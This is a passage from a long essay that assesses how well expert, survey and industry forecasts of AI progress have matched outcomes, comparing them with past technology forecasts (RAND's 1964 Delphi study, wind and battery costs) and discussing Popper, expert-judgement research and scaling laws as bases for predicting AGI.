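| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
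| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, and their forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than what most LEAP panellists forecast months later for the end of 2026. It helped that, while the survey was running, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. But the LEAP panellists could have known about this result too.

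The respondents' largest underestimate was of AI companies' revenue. The $4.7 billion starting point was already out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents expected would have given at most $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold in the year. The respondents were among the most bullish forecasters anywhere, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue. They overestimated public concern.

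### Dates that came too early

Company leaders have often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists missed predictions by Elon Musk (AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI (AI agents joining the workforce in 2025) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (AI writing 90% of code by 2025). By September 2026 it had graded five predictions, one of them as correct. The site picks the most attention-getting claims and uses AI models to check its verdicts, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

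The oldest missed prediction is from 2016, when the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training for the job. AI Forecast Ledger marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But employment figures don't test the part of Hinton's claim about skill, since an AI could read scans better than radiologists without taking their jobs.

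Driverless vehicles have also arrived much later than people promised. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. The 2016 ESPAI respondents were more cautious, giving an even chance that machines would be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by about 2027.

Most forecasters did not expect AI to transform the economy by now, and Todd credits them with correctly predicting no large effects on GDP or employment so far. The cautious majority has a clearly good record on few other subjects.

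Todd judges that superforecasters and the public have underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, followed by AI experts, while company leaders have overestimated it only a little. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen. That pattern fits either a delay of up to a year however long the forecast, or a delay that grows with the forecast, so that things take up to three times as long as predicted. The leaders' error stays small in longer forecasts only if the first is true. In late 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger, industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. A delay of up to a year would move the latest date to 2030, while tripling the wait would move it to about 2037.

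In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario that described a very rapid path to superintelligence month by month. In April 2026 they judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90% from the same group. At 65%, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years. Revenue, however, was higher than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

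This is a strong record so far for such an aggressive scenario, although the authors did the overall grading themselves. *AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were later because they thought long delays were more plausible than equally large speedups. Events that run behind the scenario therefore don't necessarily mean that they were overoptimistic.

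### Is there a bias that could be corrected?

Since 2022, experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability. The longer record suggests that it would be unwise to correct for this by moving their AGI dates earlier by a standard amount. The same correction would have made the 2016 ESPAI forecasts less accurate, since they were about right or slightly optimistic, and the predictions of the 1950s and 1960s even worse. It would also be wrong for company leaders' forecasts and for the AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts.

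The recent misses are also fewer than they seem, because scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Olympiad, along with METR's time horizon, all rose quickly for related reasons. A forecaster who did not foresee that progress would speed up in 2024 and stay fast would have got all four wrong. That is one serious mistake, and it is weak evidence of what the same person will get wrong in the 2030s.

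Forecasters also learn from their errors. If LEAP's panellists have already moved their dates earlier because of what happened in 2025, a reader who moves them earlier again is correcting twice for the same error. Alexander argues more broadly that people who have heard that forecasts are unreliable tend to adjust them in whichever direction they already favoured, and so replace the considered guesses of hundreds of people with their own.

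A better remedy is for organisers to show each panellist what the recent trend implies for a near-term forecast and ask them to justify any departure from it. The XPT participants would have done at least as well by extending trends, and the same was probably true of LEAP's panel in April 2026. This would help less with AGI, because there is no agreed measure of progress towards it whose trend panellists could extend.

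### Does underestimating benchmarks mean underestimating AGI?

Suppose two experts each gave 2050 as their median year for AGI. The first expected AI to master FrontierMath in 2035 and thought AGI would take another 15 years. The second expected AI to master it in 2026 but thought that such tests measure little of what people do at work. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath in September 2026. If the first expert still believes in the 15-year gap, their median moves to about 2041. The second can stay at 2050, because the result is what they expected.

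A good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't show whose AGI date to trust. Epoch AI names Lifland and Ege Erdil as two forecasters who disagree much more about what benchmarks mean for AGI than about how quickly the scores will rise. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later, but they were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no correlation in the XPT between accuracy on short-run questions and views on long-run risks, including the risk from AI.

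Still, the second expert's position has become harder to hold since 2025. Mathematics was a good test, because one could argue that FrontierMath rewards technique and that research needs something more. AI began solving open problems at about the same time as it mastered the benchmark. Revenue is also evidence from outside benchmarks. Companies and individuals paid for AI because they found it useful, and they paid about twice as much as even bullish forecasters had expected.

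However, mathematics is unusually easy for AI to practise because proofs can be checked. RE-Bench tasks also give quick, clear feedback, whereas real AI research involves huge amounts of code and many jobs at once, so Epoch AI warns that a high score doesn't mean AI can automate that research. The economy as a whole also looks much as the cautious forecasters said it would. It is reasonable to move an AGI date earlier to the extent that it assumed slow progress on tasks with checkable answers. LEAP's low benchmark forecasts suggest that many of its panellists made this assumption. In spring 2026 the institute also asked them what would enable or block AGI by 2040, and their answers could help show how many did.

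The XPT will provide a more direct test in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute can score its question on whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert 9%. An affirmation would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', whereas the lack of one would favour the superforecasters only slightly, by 99 to 91.

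## How well has expert elicitation predicted other technologies?

Researchers have been asking panels of experts when future technologies will arrive since the 1960s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The oldest large study covered topics ranging from contraception to mining the Moon. The best modern evidence covers only the cost of wind farms, solar panels and other energy technologies.

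### RAND's forecasts of 1964

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used Delphi, RAND's method of repeated anonymous questionnaires. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half of the respondents worked or consulted for RAND. The panellists included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, according to *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016).

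Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel returned each one. Members of the science panel first listed inventions they considered urgently needed and achievable within 50 years, and Gordon and Helmer reduced the list to 49. Panellists then divided their probability for each invention among several periods, and the organisers calculated the year by which each person gave it a 50% chance of arriving. The published date for each invention is the median of those years.

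These are some of the final forecasts:

| Development | Median year | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Worldwide coverage in 1969 |
| Contraception by pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Pill approved in the US in 1960 |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First clear success in patients in 2000 |
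| Controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power plant yet |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |

The gene-therapy forecast is impressive because it was 36 years ahead and the panel could not have extrapolated from any earlier treatment. The contraception forecast deserves less credit because the pill was already on sale when the panel met, although Bauman (2020), in the RAND retrospective *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, includes it among the predictions that came true.

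Gordon later made a quick list of hits and misses. The hits include organ transplants, artificial organs, reliable weather forecasts and automated translation. But Gordon seems to have counted any development that happened, even if it was late. The panels expected translating machines to be helping worldwide communication by 1984, but free translation good enough for everyday use came about two decades later.

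Most of the big misses were developments that the panels expected too early. The space panel expected that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon and astronauts would have flown past Mars and Venus. Its members answered at the height of the race to the Moon, when budgets were rising, and they agreed very closely on near-term dates. Politicians outside the panel later cut those budgets.

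The population forecast, by contrast, was too low. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The population was about 6.1 billion in 2000, and Bauman notes that it had reached 7.8 billion by 2020. Gordon and Helmer remarked at the time that the forecast was well below what past growth implied. The panellists had good data and a clear trend, but they expected growth to slow sooner than it did.

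### The machine with a high IQ

The automation panel's IQ question resembles those in the AGI surveys and predates Michie's by eight years. The first version of the question was when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", which is close to asking about superintelligence. At least a quarter of the answers were "never".

Gordon and Helmer thought the wording was too ambiguous, so they asked instead about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. To comprehend a test, the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median forecast was 1995 in the third questionnaire and 1990 in the fourth. General systems that could read such questions and diagrams arrived only in the 2020s, so the final median was at least thirty years too early.

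The panel also became more confident as it became less accurate. The middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025 in the third questionnaire, but from 1984 to 2000 in the fourth, a range that excludes the actual date. Across all repeated questions, the final range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the original. Some of this narrowing came from clearer wording and changes in who answered, and Gordon and Helmer warned against exaggerated claims about it.

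Three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident each development would happen. This was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. If that ratio held for the IQ question, the panel's 90% year for such a machine was about 2011 (1.8 × 26 years after 1964).

### Wind power gets cheap

Energy researchers ask an easier question, how much a technology that already works will cost. In 2015 Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 wind experts for *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*. They asked about the levelised cost of energy, which is the price per unit of electricity that a project must earn over its life to cover its costs and pay its investors. Experts gave a median forecast for a typical project, a low forecast with a 10% chance that costs would be lower, and a high forecast with a 10% chance that they would be higher.

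Wind power costs fell much faster than the experts expected. Between 2014 and 2019, they fell by 28–36% onshore and 28–49% offshore, depending on the source. Both declines were larger than in the median expert's low-cost forecast. The experts had foreseen the main cause, bigger turbines, but not how quickly turbines would grow. By 2019, 31% of the way from 2014 to 2030, turbines had already achieved 44–48% of the capacity growth that the experts expected over the whole period.

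Part of the error wasn't the experts' fault, because they were following instructions to ignore changes in interest rates and the price of materials, both of which helped to make wind cheaper. Correcting for these changes removes only a small part of the error. The experts may also have underestimated how much competition would push down prices once governments began to auction contracts instead of paying fixed rates.

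The more accurate experts tended to expect larger cost reductions and to leave a wider gap between their median and low forecasts. For onshore wind, they were also more likely to have broad expertise in markets or whole wind farms than in particular components. Whether someone worked for a company, a university or a government made no detectable difference to accuracy.

Wiser's team repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts, who expected 2050 costs to be 43% lower for onshore wind and 54% lower for ordinary offshore wind than the first survey had predicted. Almost all of the difference came from the lower starting point, since the experts expected about the same further percentage reduction as the first group had. They didn't expect costs to keep falling at the recent pace. They may be right, because five years of rapid decline don't establish a new long-term rate.

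### Experts against trend lines

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) used six energy technologies to test whether experts generally underestimate progress and whether another method would have done better, questions that one wind survey can't answer. They took elicited forecasts from earlier years, generated statistical forecasts as if made at similar times, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The longest forecasts covered ten years.

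The statistical forecasts extend one of two regularities. Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, relates cost to experience:

C = C₁ × Q^(−b)

C is the cost of a unit, Q is the number produced so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so with b = 0.32 each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. In the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced.

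The trend lines did better than the experts. Their 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from a climate research centre that took part in the study. But both methods forecast costs that were too high for five of the six. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts were again more confident, generally giving narrower ranges than the trend lines.

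The results for these six technologies aren't independent, because climate policy, cheap finance and growing markets affected many of them at once. Meng's team suggests that these changes across the energy sector explain why every method was too pessimistic. The comparison also includes only technologies with observed costs in 2019, so it leaves out any that never reached the market, along with any overly optimistic expert forecasts about them.

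Trend extrapolation has also been tested outside energy. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies by repeatedly hiding the later data and forecasting them from the earlier data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production also falls by a fixed percentage each year.

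Their forecast for solar power shows how uncertain a projection from a good trend line can be. Using data up to 2009, they projected a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, a fourfold spread. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, a spread of more than 27-fold.

Forecasts that extend past trends can also miss a change of pace. Onshore wind had historically become 10–20% cheaper with each doubling of capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 it became 35–46% cheaper per doubling. A forecast made in 2015 by extending the old trend would have been about as wrong as the experts were.

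An error in the predicted rate of progress can produce a very large error in the predicted date. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which together predicted that a battery pack would cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. The database collects published forecasts, not the results of a single structured elicitation. Battery packs have become 28% cheaper with each doubling of production, and production has grown by 60% a year. At those rates, production doubles about every eighteen months and the price falls by 20% a year, so an expert who assumes the price will fall only half as fast will soon be years behind.

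Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's characteristics than for giving the final forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation must be customised. Analysts then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When its developers tested the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. The method works because there are many past technologies to compare. Experts could rate the obstacles to AGI in the same way, but analysts would have no earlier AGIs from which to estimate an arrival date.

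### First inventions

Wind experts knew that turbines worked, whereas nobody has built AGI. Gordon and Helmer recognised this difference in 1964, when they wrote that their method could not uncover spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs and had to concentrate on developments "which can be extrapolated from the present".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues in the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even inventors can fail to see an invention coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in December 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was about 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later, he led the team that produced one. Yudkowsky argues that AI researchers' sense that AGI is decades away is therefore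 little reassurance, because the people closest to a breakthrough can think it remote shortly before they achieve it.

Wright's forecast was worse than Fermi's. Wright made his without qualification, soon after disappointing trials with a glider, and it was wrong by 48 years. Fermi gave the chain reaction a 10% chance of working, so its success doesn't show that he was badly calibrated. Other physicists, notably Leo Szilard, thought it much more likely to work, so a survey of the field in 1939 would have shown disagreement rather than a consensus against it.

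Two anecdotes show that such mistakes happen, which is most of what Yudkowsky needs, but not how often they happen. People remember Wright's prediction because the aeroplane arrived two years later, and nobody retells the story of an engineer who said "fifty years" and was right. Examples that point the other way are just as easy to find. The 1964 panel gave fusion power an even chance by 1986, and anyone who relied on that example alone would conclude that experts expect inventions far too soon.

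A fairer test starts from a list written before the outcomes were known. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had eight people with scientific backgrounds grade the forecasts, and they judged about 45% of them accurate (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). The four best-rated forecasts concerned lasers, business computers, cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasting. The four worst concerned human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for excavation and power generation, and cheap missile defence.

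Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser infers that they expected about that share to come true, partly because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. Each of the main 100 should therefore have been more than 83% likely. On that reading they were badly overconfident, although many of the forecasts were vague, the graders often disagreed, and the book said it wasn't meant to predict any particular aspect of the future. The book also records the views of two authors and their institute, so it is weaker evidence about elicitation than the RAND study.

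Lists like this are biased because they include only inventions that forecasters expected. Those inventions can arrive on time, late or never, but the lists leave out any that took forecasters by surprise. Famous anecdotes about doubters have the opposite bias, because they include only inventions that arrived. Together, the two kinds of evidence support the view that forecast dates for first inventions are often wrong by decades, but they don't show that the dates are usually too early or usually too late. Cost forecasts are better evidence of which way forecasters tend to err, because a cost can turn out higher or lower than expected.

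### Is AGI more like wind power or the first aeroplane?

In 2017, when Yudkowsky was writing, AGI looked much more like the first aeroplane, but it has since come to look more like wind power. AI systems already do many kinds of cognitive work, companies sell them, and their performance has improved fairly steadily as developers have spent more on them. If AGI comes from continuing this progress, experts will probably forecast its arrival too late and give ranges that are too narrow, as they did for energy costs and AI benchmarks.

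Many of the researchers who doubt that scaling will be enough believe that some necessary ability is still missing. If they are right, AGI still resembles the first aeroplane, because its date depends on when someone has the right idea. An expert's median could then be wrong by decades in either direction, and a smooth trend in benchmark scores would be of little help in predicting the date.

The size of these errors is easier to see when applied to an actual AGI forecast. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century, which was 24 years away in 2026. The table shows what would happen if that wait were wrong by the same proportion as some earlier forecasts:

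| Earlier forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Equivalent date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight (Wilbur Wright, 1901) | 50 years | 2 years | 2027 |
| Growth in wind turbines (2015 survey) | 16 years | About 11 years at the pace up to 2019 | 2042 |
| Machine with a high IQ (1964 panel) | 26 years | About 60 years | Early 2080s |
| Fusion power (1964 panel) | 22 years | More than 62 years | After 2093 |

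Four cases are too few to provide a correction factor, and two of them were chosen because they are famous or extreme. They do show that the forecast date for AGI depends heavily on which case is used for comparison. Using the wind case shifts the date by eight years, while using the first inventions gives dates from next year to the end of the century.

AGI seems to be a mixture of the two. Progress on tasks with checkable answers has been faster than experts predicted, as was the fall in the cost of wind power, but it is unclear whether the remaining abilities will follow. Someone who takes both possibilities seriously should give more probability to the next ten or fifteen years than the experts' median answers do, while still leaving a substantial chance that AGI arrives late in the century or beyond.

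Funding could also change when a technology arrived. Fermi's reactor was part of a wartime programme, and the forecasts of Moon bases failed after the space race lost its funding. In 1964 the weapons panel gave separate dates with and without a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, it expected such a programme to at least halve the wait. When panellists had to guess whether there would be one, their forecasts became about 30% less precise. Experts forecasting when AGI will arrive face the same problem because they must predict how long today's enormous spending on AI will last.

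## Can AGI be predicted in the way astronomers predict eclipses?

On 12 August 2026 the Moon's shadow crossed Greenland, Iceland and Spain. ABC News' *August's total solar eclipse will sweep over Spain, Iceland and Greenland* (2026) had described the route eleven days earlier. The Austrian astronomer Theodor von Oppolzer had included it in a catalogue of 8,000 eclipses published in 1887. Few of the people who travelled to see the eclipse could have worked out the date themselves, and they were right to rely on specialists for it.

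Like astronomers, AI researchers know their subject far better than the public does. They have spent years finding out what makes a neural network improve, and most people can't check their reasoning, just as they can't check a calculation of the Moon's orbit. It therefore seems inconsistent to trust astronomers' date for an eclipse but dismiss AI researchers' dates for AGI because they sound like science fiction. People sensibly defer to doctors, who are wrong far more often than astronomers, so the fact that AI researchers are sometimes wrong isn't much of a reason to dismiss them. The comparison with astronomers is a good reason to listen to AI researchers about AI, but whether it is also a reason to accept their dates for AGI depends on how astronomers predict eclipses.

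### How astronomers get the date

A solar eclipse happens when the Moon is new and also close to a node, one of the two points where its tilted orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The Moon's distance from the Earth then determines whether it looks large enough to cover the Sun. Each of these three things has its own cycle, and all three nearly line up again after about 18 years, 11 days and 8 hours, a period called the Saros. Espenak, in *Eclipses and the Saros*, gives the figures:

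| Cycle | Length in days | Cycles in one Saros | Total in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Moon to new Moon | 29.530589 | 223 | 6,585.32 |
| Closest approach to closest approach | 27.554550 | 239 | 6,585.54 |
| Node back to the same node | 27.212221 | 242 | 6,585.36 |

The eclipse of August 2026 came one Saros after that of 1 August 2008, whose shadow crossed Siberia and China. The Earth makes a third of a turn in the extra eight hours, so each eclipse falls about 120 degrees west of the one before. Because the three totals don't match exactly, a series of eclipses one Saros apart ends after 1,226 to 1,550 years.

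Ancient astronomers found such cycles in their records without knowing what caused them. Steel (2001) points out in *Making Predictions* that the repeating pattern is enough to tell when eclipses are due. Predicting the path of a total eclipse to within a fraction of a mile requires a full theory of the Moon's motion, and by 2001 the best version had about 7,000 terms.

Halley's comet was harder to predict than an eclipse, because the pull of Jupiter and Saturn makes some of its orbits take longer than others. In 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut, with Nicole Lepaute and Joseph de Lalande, spent six months calculating the effect by hand. That November Clairaut announced that the current orbit would take about 618 days longer than the last, and that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. He warned that the small quantities he had neglected could shift the date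 by a month. The comet passed on 13 March, about a month early, which was an error of roughly 5% of the delay he had calculated, or 0.1% of the 76-year orbit.

Clairaut's date was credible because it followed from equations that had passed other tests, and anyone with enough patience could repeat the calculation. Its credibility did not depend on his reputation. In 1747 he had told the Paris Academy of Sciences that Newton's law of gravity was wrong, but he withdrew the claim eighteen months later after tracing the problem to his own approximations, according to the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers' *Clairaut, Alexis-Claude* (2007).

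If two astronomers predicted different dates for the next eclipse, they could check their calculations and find the mistake, and nobody would average the dates. ESPAI's respondents disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, but they have no shared calculation to check, so the opinions themselves are the evidence.

### Popper on eclipses and revolutions

The philosopher Karl Popper compared predicting history to predicting eclipses long before anyone applied the comparison to AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that early success in predicting eclipses had encouraged the hope of predicting revolutions in the same way. He was arguing against "historicism", his name for the belief that history follows laws that social scientists can use to predict its course. Marx was his main modern example of a historicist.

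Popper argued that most scientific predictions are conditional, stating that Y will follow if X happens. Astronomers derive even eclipse forecasts, which look unconditional, from conditional laws plus the fact that the required conditions hold and will go on holding. He wrote that this works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system qualifies because vast empty space separates it from everything else and its motions repeat. He thought that such systems are rare in nature and that modern society isn't one.

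AI development meets all three conditions poorly. It is not isolated, because it depends on chip factories, electricity, interest rates and export controls. It is not stationary either, especially if AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that this was happening at that company. And the arrival of AGI is not a recurring event, because nobody has built AGI before.

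The third condition matters less than Popper suggests. In May 1993 astronomers calculated that the fragments of a broken comet, Shoemaker–Levy 9, would hit Jupiter in July 1994. No one had ever seen a comet hit a planet, but the fragments arrived on schedule. The astronomers could predict an unprecedented event because they had well-tested laws and good measurements of the fragments' positions. So being unprecedented doesn't by itself make AGI's arrival date unpredictable. The bigger problem is that no tested law connects the present state of AI to AGI.

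Even with the right laws, a system can be too complicated to predict in detail. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) gives the example of a young planetary system full of orbiting debris, where physicists can identify every relevant force but still can't predict where the objects will end up. A reader replied that simulations can give reliable predictions for such systems without an exact solution. That is true of some features of a system over some periods, as in weather forecasting, but a simulation also requires knowing the laws.

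### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Popper's other argument seems to apply to AGI even more directly. An essay in Mises Wire sets it out in three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can rationally predict the future growth of knowledge.
3. So nobody can rationally predict the future course of history.

The second step is almost a matter of logic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, if we could predict what we will know in the future, we would know it already. An expert who could describe today exactly how engineers will build AGI in 2040 would already know how to build it.

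People can sometimes predict when a discovery will be made, even though nobody can foretell its content. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, no one could have written down the human genetic sequence, but the organisers planned to finish in about fifteen years. They could estimate this because they knew how to read DNA and roughly how much of it there was to read. They finished in April 2003, more than two years early. Definitions of AGI also leave the content open, because they specify what a system must be able to do and not how it works.

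AGI may need an idea that nobody has had yet, in which case forecasters can't measure how much work remains. They can still give a probability. Someone who thinks the idea has a 2% chance of turning up in any year, if it hasn't already, should give it a 1 − 0.98²⁴ chance of turning up within 24 years, or about 38%. Popper's argument doesn't make that estimate incoherent, but he could fairly ask where the 2% came from. The best available basis for it is how often researchers have solved comparable problems, and people disagree about which problems are comparable.

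Popper's critics also think he claimed too much. The philosopher Richard Hudelson argued that Popper never showed that laws of social development are unknowable. Even if Popper was right about that, he was arguing against unconditional prophecies, such as "AGI will arrive in 2027". A panel that spreads its probability over most of a century isn't making that kind of prophecy, but people still need some other reason to believe its numbers.

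### When is expert judgement reliable?

One such reason would be that experts in general judge well. The psychologist James Shanteau found that some do and some don't, and that the difference lies largely in the task. In *Competence in Experts* (1992) he listed astronomers, chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges among the professions that research had found to perform well. Stockbrokers, intelligence analysts, court judges and clinical psychologists were among those that had performed badly. The table applies most of the task features he identified to eclipses and to AGI:

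| Feature that helps experts | Next eclipse | Arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays much the same | Orbits barely change in a lifetime | Methods and hardware change every year |
| It doesn't depend on human behaviour | It doesn't | It depends on investors, governments and rival companies |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | Yes | No, definitions differ widely |
| The task repeats | Two to five solar eclipses a year | Once at most |
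| Feedback is available | Within months | Possibly not for decades |
| The problem splits into parts | Each body's pull can be calculated | Partly, but some parts may be unknown |
| Formal aids exist | Tested equations | Models whose dates differ by centuries |

AGI forecasting looks much more like stockbroking than astronomy. Astronomers' good record comes partly from the problems they work on, so they wouldn't necessarily predict AGI better than AI researchers.

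Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from opposing camps in the study of intuition, reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied firefighters whose snap judgements saved lives, while Kahneman had spent decades documenting how badly confident people can judge. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

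Their first condition, regularity, doesn't require certainty. Poker, their example, is uncertain but regular enough for good players to learn the odds. AI might be regular in this sense, since more computing power and better training have improved performance for years. AGI forecasts fail the second condition, which is that people can learn from the results of their judgments. A poker player finds out the result of a hand in minutes, but a researcher who said in 2016 that HLMI had an even chance of arriving by 2061 could wait 45 years for a conclusive result.

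AI researchers get quick feedback on some of their judgments, though not on when AGI will arrive. They can learn within days or weeks whether a training method works, and can check a benchmark forecast within a year. Kahneman and Klein used the term "fractionated expertise" to describe professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. The two also warned that experts often can't tell where their skill ends, because they feel just as confident beyond that point. An AI researcher may therefore feel as sure about a forecast for 2045 as about the result of next month's training run.

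Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, though, and an expert can also reason step by step from evidence. Panels such as LEAP ask for written reasons, which other people can check. The more a forecast rests on such reasons, the more it resembles an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, where it matters little who did the calculation.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An AGI forecast, unlike an eclipse forecast, could change when the predicted event happens. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 might persuade investors to pay for data centres, which would bring the date forward, or alarm a government into restricting AI, which would push it back. Popper called this kind of influence the "Oedipus effect", after the mythical king whose father helped fulfil a prophecy by trying to avoid it.

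Forecasts in computing have affected the outcomes they predicted before. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years. From the 1990s the chip industry drew up shared roadmaps based on continued doubling, and companies planned their research to keep up with them, which helped the trend continue.

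A forecast can still be right after everyone has reacted to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon made the same point about election forecasts. Suppose everyone hears a forecast of how many years away AGI is. If forecasts of an early arrival attract investment, the true wait might be 10 years plus half the published figure. If they prompt restrictions instead, it might be 30 years minus half the published figure. In either case, a published forecast of 20 years would be correct.

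| Published forecast | True wait if early forecasts attract investment | True wait if early forecasts prompt restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 30 years | 25 years | 15 years |

In both cases a forecast of 20 years comes true and the others don't. A forecaster who knew exactly how people would react could find that figure. No one has measured how AGI forecasts affect investment or regulation, and both reactions probably happen at once. A single survey of researchers presumably has much less effect than what the heads of AI companies tell their investors, so the practical problem for most elicitations is predicting how people will react to everyone else's forecasts.

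Forecasters can avoid some of this by stating conditions, as Lifland's group and Christiano did when they assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This turns a prophecy into the kind of conditional prediction that Popper considered legitimate. But if governments do slow AI down, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

Astronomers also have an easier task because their predictions don't depend on disputed definitions. When they voted in 2006 to stop classifying Pluto as a planet, their predictions of its position didn't change. Changing the definition of AGI can move the forecast by decades, as the gap between HLMI and FAOL showed.

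### Can AI trends take the place of orbits?

AI now has regularities that researchers can measure, which was hardly true when Michie ran his survey in 1972. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, reported *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as computing power grows:

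L ∝ C^(−0.05)

L is the error, C is the computing power, and the formula assumes that developers use the computing power efficiently. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), a cut of about 11%. The relationship held over many orders of magnitude, so it looks more like a law than most relationships in the social sciences do. But it predicts only how well a model guesses the next piece of text. It can't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows how low the error would have to go.

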